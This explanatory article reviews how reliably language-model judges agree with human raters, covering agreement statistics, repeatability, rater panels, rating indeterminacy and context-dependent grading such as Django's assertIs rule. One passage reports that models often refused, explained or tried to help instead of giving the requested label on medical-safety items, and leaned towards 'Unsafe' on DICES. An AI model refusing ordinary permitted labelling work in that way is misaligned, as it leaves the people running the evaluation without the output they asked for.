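# How reliable model-based judges are across tasks, and why context-dependent work is harder to grade

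## What a model-based judge does, and when a grade depends on context

A model-based judge is a language model that grades, compares or checks the output of another system in place of a human rater. A language model is a program, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It is also used in industry, where *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments. How closely a judge's grades match people's grades varies a great deal between tasks, partly because the right grade sometimes depends on something outside the text being graded.

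### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's prompt normally contains the request given to the system being graded, that system's output and the grading criteria. It may also include a reference answer or supporting documents. The judge's view is everything in the prompt, plus anything the judge retrieves if it can open files or run searches.

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of judges in software engineering, defines a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item or items under evaluation and, optionally, a reference. The function returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The result can be a score for one output (such as 7 out of 10), a preference between two outputs, a ranking of several, or a set of yes-or-no verdicts on a checklist. Each requirement on the checklist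 is a rubric criterion, such as "the reply gives the delivery date".

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring outputs one at a time requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may change with a different judge model.

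What the judge is shown matters at least as much as the format. In the same paper, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. Under a plain prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When GPT-4 first solved each problem on its own and then graded the same answers with its solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20.

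### Why judges came into use

People are slow and expensive raters. In a survey cited by He et al., 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge required. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the overlap in wording between an output and a reference text, so someone has to write the reference, and a good answer in different words scores badly. Developers can write and run tests for program code, but this also takes labour, and the tests don't measure readability.

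Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of model-based judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. One question asks first for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes.

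Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. (Random guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them.) Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Norman and colleagues later ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models released as late as March 2026, and found that agreement without ties was still between 79% and 85%. Because human raters agreed with each other on only 81% of comparisons, later judges had little room to improve on GPT-4's result.

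This study did a lot to establish judges as a normal tool, and its finding is sound for what it covered. But a rater can grade the Hawaii post with little more than the request and the post itself, while much of the work people now give to judges requires context from outside the request and the response.

### Holding the output fixed

A grade depends on context if the same request and output would deserve a different grade in different surroundings.

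A shop's chatbot might tell a customer, "You can return the shoes within 30 days." The sentence is clear and polite in any shop, but it is correct in a shop with a 30-day return policy and wrong in one with a 14-day policy. Grading its clarity is generic quality assessment, which covers properties that a reader can judge from the request and the output alone. Grading its correctness is context-dependent because the right verdict can change with information outside the output, even when the output stays the same. The distinction applies to criteria more than to whole tasks, since one sentence can require both kinds of grading.

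Context dependence is also different from difficulty. One MT-Bench question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The answer is 0 whatever the context, so the question counts as generic, even though GPT-4 did badly at judging mathematics. A more capable judge can calculate f(2), but it still can't work out a shop's return policy without being shown it.

Suppose the same request and output occur equally often in two settings, and the output should pass in the first and fail in the second. If the judge's input is identical in both settings, it passes the output with the same probability p in each. It is then right with probability p in the first setting and 1 − p in the second, so its average accuracy is one half for any p, and therefore for any model used as the judge.

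### A patch that works and should still fail

Software offers clearer examples than return policies, because projects write down many of their rules. A codebase is all of a program's source files. A patch, or diff, is a proposed set of changes to the codebase, and it becomes a pull request when its author submits it for review. Maintainers, the people responsible for the project, decide whether to accept it. They rely partly on a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and check the results. They also expect contributors to follow the project's conventions, which are its rules and habits for writing code, tests, documentation and commit messages (the short notes saved with each change).

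Django is a free toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the SWE-CC benchmark of project rules, describes a patch to Django by a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. The patch passes the whole test suite, but it uses `self.assertTrue(all(...))`, and Django's guidelines require `assertIs` for Boolean checks.

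A Boolean is a value that is either True or False, and a test can use either command to check that something is true. `assertTrue` accepts anything that Python treats as true, including the number 42 and any non-empty text, while `assertIs(x, True)` accepts only True itself. Django's *Coding style*, the project's standards for contributors, gives this difference as the reason for the rule, since the stricter command catches code that returns another value Python treats as true when it should return True.

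In this patch, though, the difference has no effect. Python's `all(...)` checks whether every item in a collection counts as true, and it returns only True or False, so the two commands would pass and fail in the same cases. On Python's issue tracker, ezio.melotti (2013) said of a similar choice that both options work when the value can only be True or False. So the violation doesn't show up in the test result, and a Python programmer who had never read Django's rules would have little reason to object.

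The agent's line is a real fault in Django, because the project chose the rule and has stuck to it. In the Django forum thread *Clarifying assertIs style guideline*, one participant found `assertIs` less elegant and called the rule "somewhat rigid", but wanted to keep it. They argued that it had caught subtle bugs, and that a looser version would leave reviewers debating what counts as "a boolean produced by Django". The agent's line might well have been acceptable under such a version, since `all(...)` is part of Python, not Django.

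To fail the patch, a judge needs the fix, the tests that the agent wrote, and either Django's guidelines or a way to open them. If the prompt holds only the bug report and the patch, the judge can still use whatever it retained about Django from training. That may be enough for a project this well known, but it would not be for a company's private codebase.

The judge then has to find the rule, with nothing in the patch to point to it. The rule is one sentence on a long page that also covers import order, spacing inside templates, the name of the first parameter in a view function and a ban on "we" in comments.

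Applying the rule is a separate step, and the rule goes against ordinary Python habits. People have trouble with it too. In 2018 someone started a discussion on the Django users' mailing list titled *Is assertIs being misused in Tutorial Part 5?* A later ticket on the project's tracker, *Use .assertTrue instead of .assertIs(..., True) in the unit testing section*, proposed changing the tutorial, and the person who filed it guessed that the text was older than the `assertTrue` command. Mariusz Felisiak closed the ticket as "wontfix" and quoted the style rule. By similar reasoning, a judge given the rule will still pass the patch if it decides that the two commands are equivalent here and that the rule therefore doesn't matter.

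Some of what a judge needs may not be in any rule. According to the same Django page, contributors should treat matching the style of the surrounding code as a primary goal, ahead of Python's general style guide, and the person who merges the patch makes the final judgment on readability. A judge can find the surrounding style in the neighbouring files, but that person's view of what is readable isn't written down.

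In the return-policy example, the same line from the agent would not be marked down in a project with no such rule. Commit messages show the dependence on context even more clearly, since projects can have opposite conventions. Django's convention is a past-tense subject line ending in a full stop, as in "Added truncation to Truncator." According to Dang and colleagues, most projects use the imperative and no full stop, so a checker that followed the common habit would penalize correct Django messages and accept incorrect ones. They also observe that two patches can be byte-for-byte identical while only one complies, because some rules govern how the contributor worked. For example, if contributors must run the tests before committing, a judge can check compliance only against a record of the agent's actions.

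### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Dang and colleagues considered using a model-based judge for their benchmark but decided against it. They wrote that the same work might score differently on a second grading, and that one model's compliance would depend on another model's judgment. They compiled the rules into ordinary code instead. The first objection is about whether a judge gives the same grade each time and the second is about whether the grade is right, two questions that people often confuse.

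Repeatability is easy to measure by giving the judge the same item several times and comparing the verdicts. Some judges do poorly even on this test. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1 had a self-agreement of 0.265 across three runs on MT-Bench, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.507, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. A judge that passes an item on one run and fails it on another must be wrong on one of them, so poor repeatability limits accuracy.

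A judge's consistency doesn't guarantee that its verdicts are correct. A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would repeat itself perfectly. Qwen 3 8B, a small model in the study by Norman and colleagues, comes close to this. Its self-agreement was 0.992, the highest in the study, yet when it judged every pair in both orders, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively right verdicts, its agreement with the correct answers was third lowest of the 21 judges.

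Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same gap with scores. Two small, older judges each graded 300 short responses three times from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, the other for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340 (1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly), while the human raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The study shows that a judge can be consistent and still match human ratings poorly, but the size of the gap should not be applied to current systems, because these were weak judges grading the output of a very weak model.

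Repeatability also depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat scores, depending on the judge. Lowering it made the scores steadier but barely changed each judge's severity, its general tendency to mark high or low.

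For the same reason, averaging many runs reduces only part of the error. Suppose each score is the true grade plus a fixed bias b plus random noise with variance σ². Averaging k independent scores reduces the noise variance to σ²/k but leaves b unchanged. Missing context acts like b. A judge that hasn't been shown Django's rule may pass the `assertTrue` patch on all of a hundred runs, and someone will notice the error only by comparing the verdict with what Django's maintainers require.

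## How agreement is measured, and whose ratings set the standard

Researchers check a judge's verdicts against reference labels, which are the verdicts settled beforehand as correct for a set of items. These labels may come from human raters, tests, or a recorded decision, such as a maintainer's decision to merge a patch. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. Many studies report little else, even though a useless judge can score well on it.

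### Three judges with 85% agreement

Suppose a project's maintainers have sorted 100 patches into 85 acceptable ones and 15 bad ones. Judge A passes all 100, so its raw agreement with the maintainers is 85%, but they learn nothing from its verdicts. Judge B catches 5 of the bad patches and fails 5 good ones, which makes 80 correct passes and 5 correct failures, or 85% again. Judge C catches all 15 bad patches but also fails 15 good ones, so its agreement is also 85%.

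| | Good patches passed | Bad patches caught | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 85 of 85 | 0 of 15 | 85% | 0 | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| Judge B | 80 of 85 | 5 of 15 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Judge C | 70 of 85 | 15 of 15 | 85% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects raw agreement for chance:

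κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the chance agreement, or how often the judge and the maintainers would match if each passed and failed patches at their usual rates without looking at them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Judge A passes 100% of the patches and the maintainers pass 85%, so pₑ = 1.00 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85, and kappa is 0. Judge B passes 90%, so pₑ = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32.

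Scott's pi (π) has the same formula as kappa, but its pₑ comes from the average of the two raters' frequencies. If m is the average pass rate, pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². For Judge A, m is 0.925 and pₑ is 0.861, so pi is about −0.08. Kappa and pi differ most when a judge is far more lenient or severe than people are. A judge that failed all 100 patches would still have a kappa of 0, but its pi would be −0.74. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used kappa in an early version and then switched to pi, citing well-documented theoretical problems with kappa.

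Krippendorff's alpha (α) is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and pass-or-fail labels, it gives almost the same value as pi. Its advantage is that it also works with more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

How a measure treats near misses can change the result a lot. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge with five experts on a five-level score and found exact agreement of only 66.7%. The same verdicts had a kappa of 0.84 with quadratic weights, which count a miss by two levels four times as much as a miss by one, so most of the misses were small. Small misses can still matter in some uses. If the pass mark is 4, scoring a 4 as a 3 turns a pass into a fail. Artstein and Poesio's survey *Inter-Coder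 Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) argued that weighted coefficients of this kind may suit many labelling tasks better than unweighted kappa, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

### When bad items are rare

Balanced accuracy gives the acceptable and the unacceptable items equal say, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = (share of acceptable items passed + share of unacceptable items failed) / 2

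For Judge B this is (80/85 + 5/15) / 2, or about 0.64. Any judge that gives everything the same verdict scores 0.50.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argued for this measure because people mostly use judges to compare how often systems do something, such as write a bad patch. Suppose a judge marks as bad a share t of the bad patches and a share f of the good ones. If the true share of bad patches is x, the judge reports a share y = t·x + f·(1 − x). When the true shares for two systems differ by Δx, the judge reports a difference of (t − f)·Δx. The factor t − f is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2.

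Judge B has a J of about 0.27. If one coding agent writes bad patches 15% of the time and another 35% of the time, Judge B will flag 10% of the first agent's patches and about 15.5% of the second's, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 5.5 points. Judge A will flag none of either agent's patches.

Kappa is less suitable for this purpose because it changes with the share of bad items. If Judge B kept the same error rates in a project where only 1% of patches were bad, its raw agreement would rise to about 94% and its kappa would fall to about 0.08, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.64.

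The choice of measure can also decide which judge a team picks. Collot and colleagues scored two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second had higher raw accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked systems best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for raw accuracy. The simulation drew error rates evenly from 0 to 1 and so included many judges worse than guessing, which means these percentages shouldn't be read as a forecast.

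The algebra is sound, but it assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every system. A judge that is more lenient towards one system's style will distort the comparison in a way that J doesn't measure. Half of the balanced accuracy also depends on the rarer class, so the estimate is imprecise when that class has few examples. Judge B caught 5 of 15 bad patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 58% for its true catch rate.

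Collot and colleagues also hold that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. That is fair when the labels come from reliable tests, but there is still reason to measure how much two raters agree beyond chance when the labels come from people who disagree with one another.

### A gap that is mostly about ties

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is itself now used as an argument against model-based judges. Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They wrote that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attributed the gap to chance agreement.

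The arithmetic doesn't support this. Norman and colleagues give the chance level on MT-Bench as about one third, the rate for random guessing when ties count. With pₒ = 0.85 and pₑ = 0.33, kappa would be about 0.78. The likelier cause is that their raw agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time. That gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49, which is very close to the kappas Norman and colleagues report.

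The low kappas reflect a weakness, but much of it is in deciding when two answers are equally good. A team that only needs to know which of two clearly different answers is better can give more weight to the higher number.

### Agreement and ranking

Some studies report a correlation instead of agreement. The usual kind, Pearson's, uses the scores themselves, while rank correlation uses only their order. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A judge that marked every system ten points lower than people did would have a rank correlation of 1, even though none of its scores matched theirs.

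Thakur and colleagues had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions, then asked 13 judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, to mark each answer right or wrong against a list of reference answers. Mistral 7B, a small model, agreed with the human graders at a pi of only 0.66, and a rule that looked for a reference answer anywhere in the response reached 0.64. Yet their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99, as high as GPT-4 Turbo's, because their errors were consistent enough across models to leave the order nearly unchanged.

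The nine models ranged from the smallest Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so many were easy to tell apart. Ranking closely matched systems would be a harder test. A high rank correlation also doesn't help a maintainer, who has to accept or reject each patch individually.

Raw agreement was a poor guide to the scores as well. Some judges that matched people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score. When pi was above 0.8, the difference was at most about 5 points.

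### The human ceiling

The score a judge can reasonably reach depends on how well people agree. The human ceiling is the agreement that one human rater reaches with the other raters or with their combined label. For the trivia answers, three people agreed with their own majority vote at a pi of 0.96. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, was 8 points lower. Since people had so little trouble with the task, the gap comes from the judge's own errors.

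People agree much less on MT-Bench. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found an alpha of 0.478 between human raters, and alphas between humans and judges of 0.426 for Qwen 3, 0.396 for GPT-4 and 0.239 for Llama 3.1. All are far below the usual threshold of 0.8, but Qwen 3 comes close to the human figure, and a judge can't be expected to agree strongly with people who agree only weakly with each other. Agreement in code review can't be expected to reach 100% either, because maintainers sometimes reject patches that their own project has already merged.

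A judge's agreement with experts can be fairly compared with the experts' agreement with each other only if both are measured against the same kind of label. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports a kappa of 0.77 between the judge and the combined label of five experts on one of its three scores. This falls within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 for pairs of experts, but a combined label is usually steadier than any one person's. The paper also reports the judge's agreement with each expert separately, from 0.66 to 0.88, which is better evidence that the judge disagreed with the experts no more than they disagreed with each other.

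The same effect allows a judge to score above the human figure without being a better rater than people. Suppose each person sides with the majority with probability q on every comparison. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with a person with probability q. On MT-Bench, two people agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, so q is about 0.89 and this judge would agree with a person 89% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on most comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the highest agreement a judge could reach can be as low as 81%. GPT-4's 85% is between these two figures.

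### Verdicts that change on a second run

Poor repeatability can keep a judge below the human ceiling. *Rating Roulette* measured repeatability on MT-Bench and on SummaC, where judges label news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. Over three runs with the same prompt on SummaC, each judge's alpha with itself was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons. Repeatability also varied with the property being rated. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, their fluency ratings were the least repeatable.

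A majority vote over the three runs raised balanced accuracy on SummaC slightly, from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. The study also concludes that switching off random sampling, so that the model always gives the same output, hurts accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the losses were between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A safer conclusion is that switching off sampling did not improve accuracy.

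Norman and colleagues ran newer judges at temperature 0 and found much higher self-agreement, averaging 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found less consistency at the default temperature. It had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority verdict for that pair, averaged 13.6%, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run result with 95% probability. The median pair had a flip rate of about 5%, but more than a quarter of the pairs were above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the flipping may come from a preference for one position.

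People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy had annotators repeat four language-labelling tasks after some time and found that individuals contradicted their own earlier answers. Most benchmarks record each person's rating only once, so they can't separate this inconsistency from real differences between raters.

### The grading scale

To test whether the grading scale affects scores, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, and had 12 graduate students and six language models rate all of them on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The choice of scale made a difference, even though raters could use fractions on every scale and a 3.5 out of 5 could therefore become exactly a 7 out of 10.

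Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences in rater severity or random error. Unlike a Pearson correlation, the ICC falls when one rater marks everything lower than another.

The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). But 0–10 did better than 0–5 on MT-Bench (0.570 against 0.517), and 0–100 did best on STS-B, where raters score how similar two sentences are. With 25 items per benchmark, differences this small may be partly noise. The study is good evidence that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence for using 0–5.

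The same data show how much an ICC depends on the items. On the 0–5 scale, scores from models and people differed by 8.5% of the scale's length on MT-Bench and by 13% on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements, yet the ICC was lower on MT-Bench (0.517) than on ToxiGen (0.862). An ICC can be low even when the scores are close, if the items differ little in quality. Temperature mattered less. When Li and colleagues reran two of the models at four temperature settings, agreement with people on the 0–5 scale changed by at most about 0.04.

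### Two panels, one set of summaries

These statistics all take the reference labels as given, so changing the raters can completely change the result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, showed this with SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Most benchmarks merge their raters' scores into one label, but SummEval kept the expert and crowdworker ratings separate.

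Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One expert and the other two | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
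| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

This judge looks fairly good when measured against the experts' ratings alone, but worthless when measured against the crowdworkers' alone. On relevance, it agreed with the experts as well as one expert agreed with the other two.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, which they would not have done if they had clicked at random. Both panels would also have passed a standard check for noisy labels, which estimates the reliability of a panel's average from the agreement between single raters. If two raters correlate at R₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁). For coherence, this gives 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The highest correlation that a judge could be expected to reach is the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.9 for both panels.

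The expert panel's average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge does not explain the poor prediction. When Narayanan tried six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip along the way, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never went above about 0.05. Summary length did not explain the gap. *Rating Roulette* had found the same split on SummEval using a different statistic, with an alpha between experts and crowdworkers of at most 0.247 on any property.

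The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied instead with the article, which accounted for 11% to 16%. They seem to have responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, which is a poor standard for deciding which system writes better summaries. A team that wants to compare systems therefore has good reason to prefer the experts' ratings.

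This doesn't make crowdworkers bad raters in general. The SummEval crowdworkers were screened native speakers of English, and they rated once and anonymously. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, which must have helped them agree. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap, and the study covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. It is also hard to repeat, because only SummEval, of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, had what is needed to compare individual items. The size of the gap may well be unusual, but even one clear case shows that an agreement figure means little without a description of the raters.

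The point also applies to context-dependent grading. If a panel of experienced Python programmers who had never read Django's rules graded the patch with `assertTrue`, they would probably all pass it. A judge that also passed it would match them perfectly. The panel and the judge would both be wrong under Django's rules, but no reliability statistic would reveal the error. The reference labels for such work have to come from people who know the context.

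### When more than one rating is defensible

A single well-informed rater may think that either of two labels fits an item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters who are each sure of their answer, but the two look the same in the data if raters have to pick one label.

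Suppose 40% of raters mark a comment as toxic and 60% mark it as not toxic. It could be that every rater thinks only the label they chose fits. It could also be that 20% think only "toxic" fits, 40% think only "not toxic" fits, and the other 40% would accept either and split evenly when they have to choose. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, but the share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 40% in the first and 60% in the second. A website that removes comments that most people could reasonably call toxic should therefore keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

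Guerdan and colleagues proved that this information can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit. This complicates choosing a judge, because models and people may break such ties differently. For example, a judge might agree exactly with the raters in the second case about which labels fit, but always answer "not toxic" when both do. Over many runs, it would answer "toxic" 20% of the time, while people would do so 40% of the time. It would then look worse than a judge that disagrees with the raters about which labels fit but happens to answer "toxic" 40% of the time.

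Researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for a single label and for its response set, meaning every label that could reasonably apply. The models differed in how they chose when more than one label seemed reasonable. When a model gave the negative label for fluency, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. In one toxicity comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers scored the models against single labels. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's.

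That result depends on a large assumption. The researchers had only forced choices from people, not response sets, so they simulated the missing data by varying how often a person who had picked one label would also have accepted the other. They took the plausible range for this rate from the models' own behaviour. The 30% therefore depends on people breaking ties in a certain way, and it is at the upper end of the results. When the simulated people rarely accepted a second label, the best of the ordinary measures did nearly as well as the new one. The argument that forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge is convincing, but how often this happens in practice will be unknown until someone collects response sets from human raters.

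Guerdan and colleagues prefer to remove the ambiguity from the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option that raters are told to choose whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, they recommend asking both people and judges for response sets, which include every label they would accept. Agreement is then measured by comparing the share of people who accept each label with the share of the judge's runs that do, and averaging the squared differences. A team that already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small part of its data and use them to estimate response sets for the rest. In their experiments, doing this with 100 items worked almost as well as having full response sets.

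If only forced-choice ratings are available, they suggest comparing the whole distribution of labels instead of the majority label. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's distribution from the human one, which grows quickly when the judge gives little weight to a label that many people chose. None of these methods covers continuous scores, such as a mark from 1 to 100.

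Some indeterminacy goes away once a rater has more information. Guerdan and colleagues list missing context and vague definitions among its causes. A rater who doesn't know the shop's policy could defend either verdict on the chatbot's promise of 30 days to return the shoes. A "maybe" option would record the doubt accurately, but a copy of the policy would remove it. For many comments rated for toxicity, more information wouldn't settle the rating, because people who have all the facts may still disagree about what counts as toxic.

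## How agreement varies across tasks and properties

SummEval covers only one task, and a judge's agreement with people also varies from task to task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of this variation. The researchers gathered 20 datasets that people had already labelled, with more than 70,000 items, and had 11 language models label the same items. The collection, JUDGE-BENCH, includes translations, news summaries, chatbot replies, recipes, grammar examples and chains of reasoning.

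### One judge on many datasets

Most of the datasets came with the instructions the human raters followed. Bavaresco and colleagues gave the models the same instructions, plus a line telling them to pick one of the allowed answers without explaining it. For the other datasets, they based the prompt on the description in the original paper.

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa where raters had chosen between categories, and with Spearman's rank correlation where they had given grades. Kappa values and rank correlations can't be compared directly. For datasets with several ratings per item, the study also estimated the human ceiling by comparing randomly drawn individual ratings with the combined label.

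GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, had the highest average rank correlation (0.50) and tied with Llama 3.1 70B for the highest average kappa (0.28). Its results on single datasets were very uneven. These are some of its kappas:

| What the judge decides | Dataset | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies follows the instruction | LLMBar, natural | 0.84 | not available |
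| The same, with bad replies designed to fool a judge | LLMBar, adversarial | 0.58 | not available |
| Whether a summary is true to its article | QAGS | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a logical argument is sound | Inferential strategies | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| How serious a medical question is and how risky the answer | Medical-safety | 0.01 | not available |
| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | DICES-990 | −0.24 | 0.27 |

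And these are some of its rank correlations:

| What the judge grades | Dataset | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on school mathematics problems | ROSCOE-GSM8K | 0.82 | not available |
| Recipes written by a model | Recipe-generation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | WMT 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | WMT 2023 | 0.22 | not available |
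| Replies in a casual chat | Persona Chat | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The two translation results show that agreement can vary within the same task. Both datasets cover the same pair of languages, but the raters in 2020 were professional translators who used a scale from 0 to 6, while those in 2023 were professionals and semi-professionals who used a slider from 0 to 100. The translations also differed. Any of these differences could have lowered the correlation, so a team can't rely on a published figure for "translation" when its own texts, raters or scale are different. *Rating Roulette* reached a similar conclusion about checking summaries for factual consistency, where Qwen 3 was the best judge overall but not on every dataset.

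The scores near and below zero have more than one cause. GPT-4o gave a usable answer to only about 35% of the medical questions. Models often refused, explained or tried to help instead of choosing a label, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random label, which pulls kappa towards 0. But Llama 3.1 70B gave usable answers 96% of the time and still had a kappa of −0.03, so missing answers can't fully explain the low scores. On DICES, all of GPT-4o's answers were usable, and the low scores came from models' tendency to answer "Unsure" or "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". A longer explanation of safety in the prompt didn't help, and it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from −0.13 to −0.36 on the expert-rated part of DICES.

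People also disagreed a lot about DICES, as its ceiling of 0.27 shows. But disagreement between people doesn't explain all the variation. Raters were unanimous about which logical arguments were sound, yet GPT-4o reached only 0.42. On the recipes, GPT-4o scored above the ceiling, though with only 52 recipes the difference may be chance.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before giving its verdict raised its kappa on the adversarial pairs from 0.58 to 0.67 but lowered its correlation on recipes from 0.78 to 0.67.

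### Patterns by property, rater and author

Bavaresco and colleagues also averaged the results in several ways, including by property. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability (whether a reply would be plausible in a conversation) and verbosity (whether a recipe is free of needless repetition). Two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. All the models did badly on engagingness (whether a chat reply is interesting or dull).

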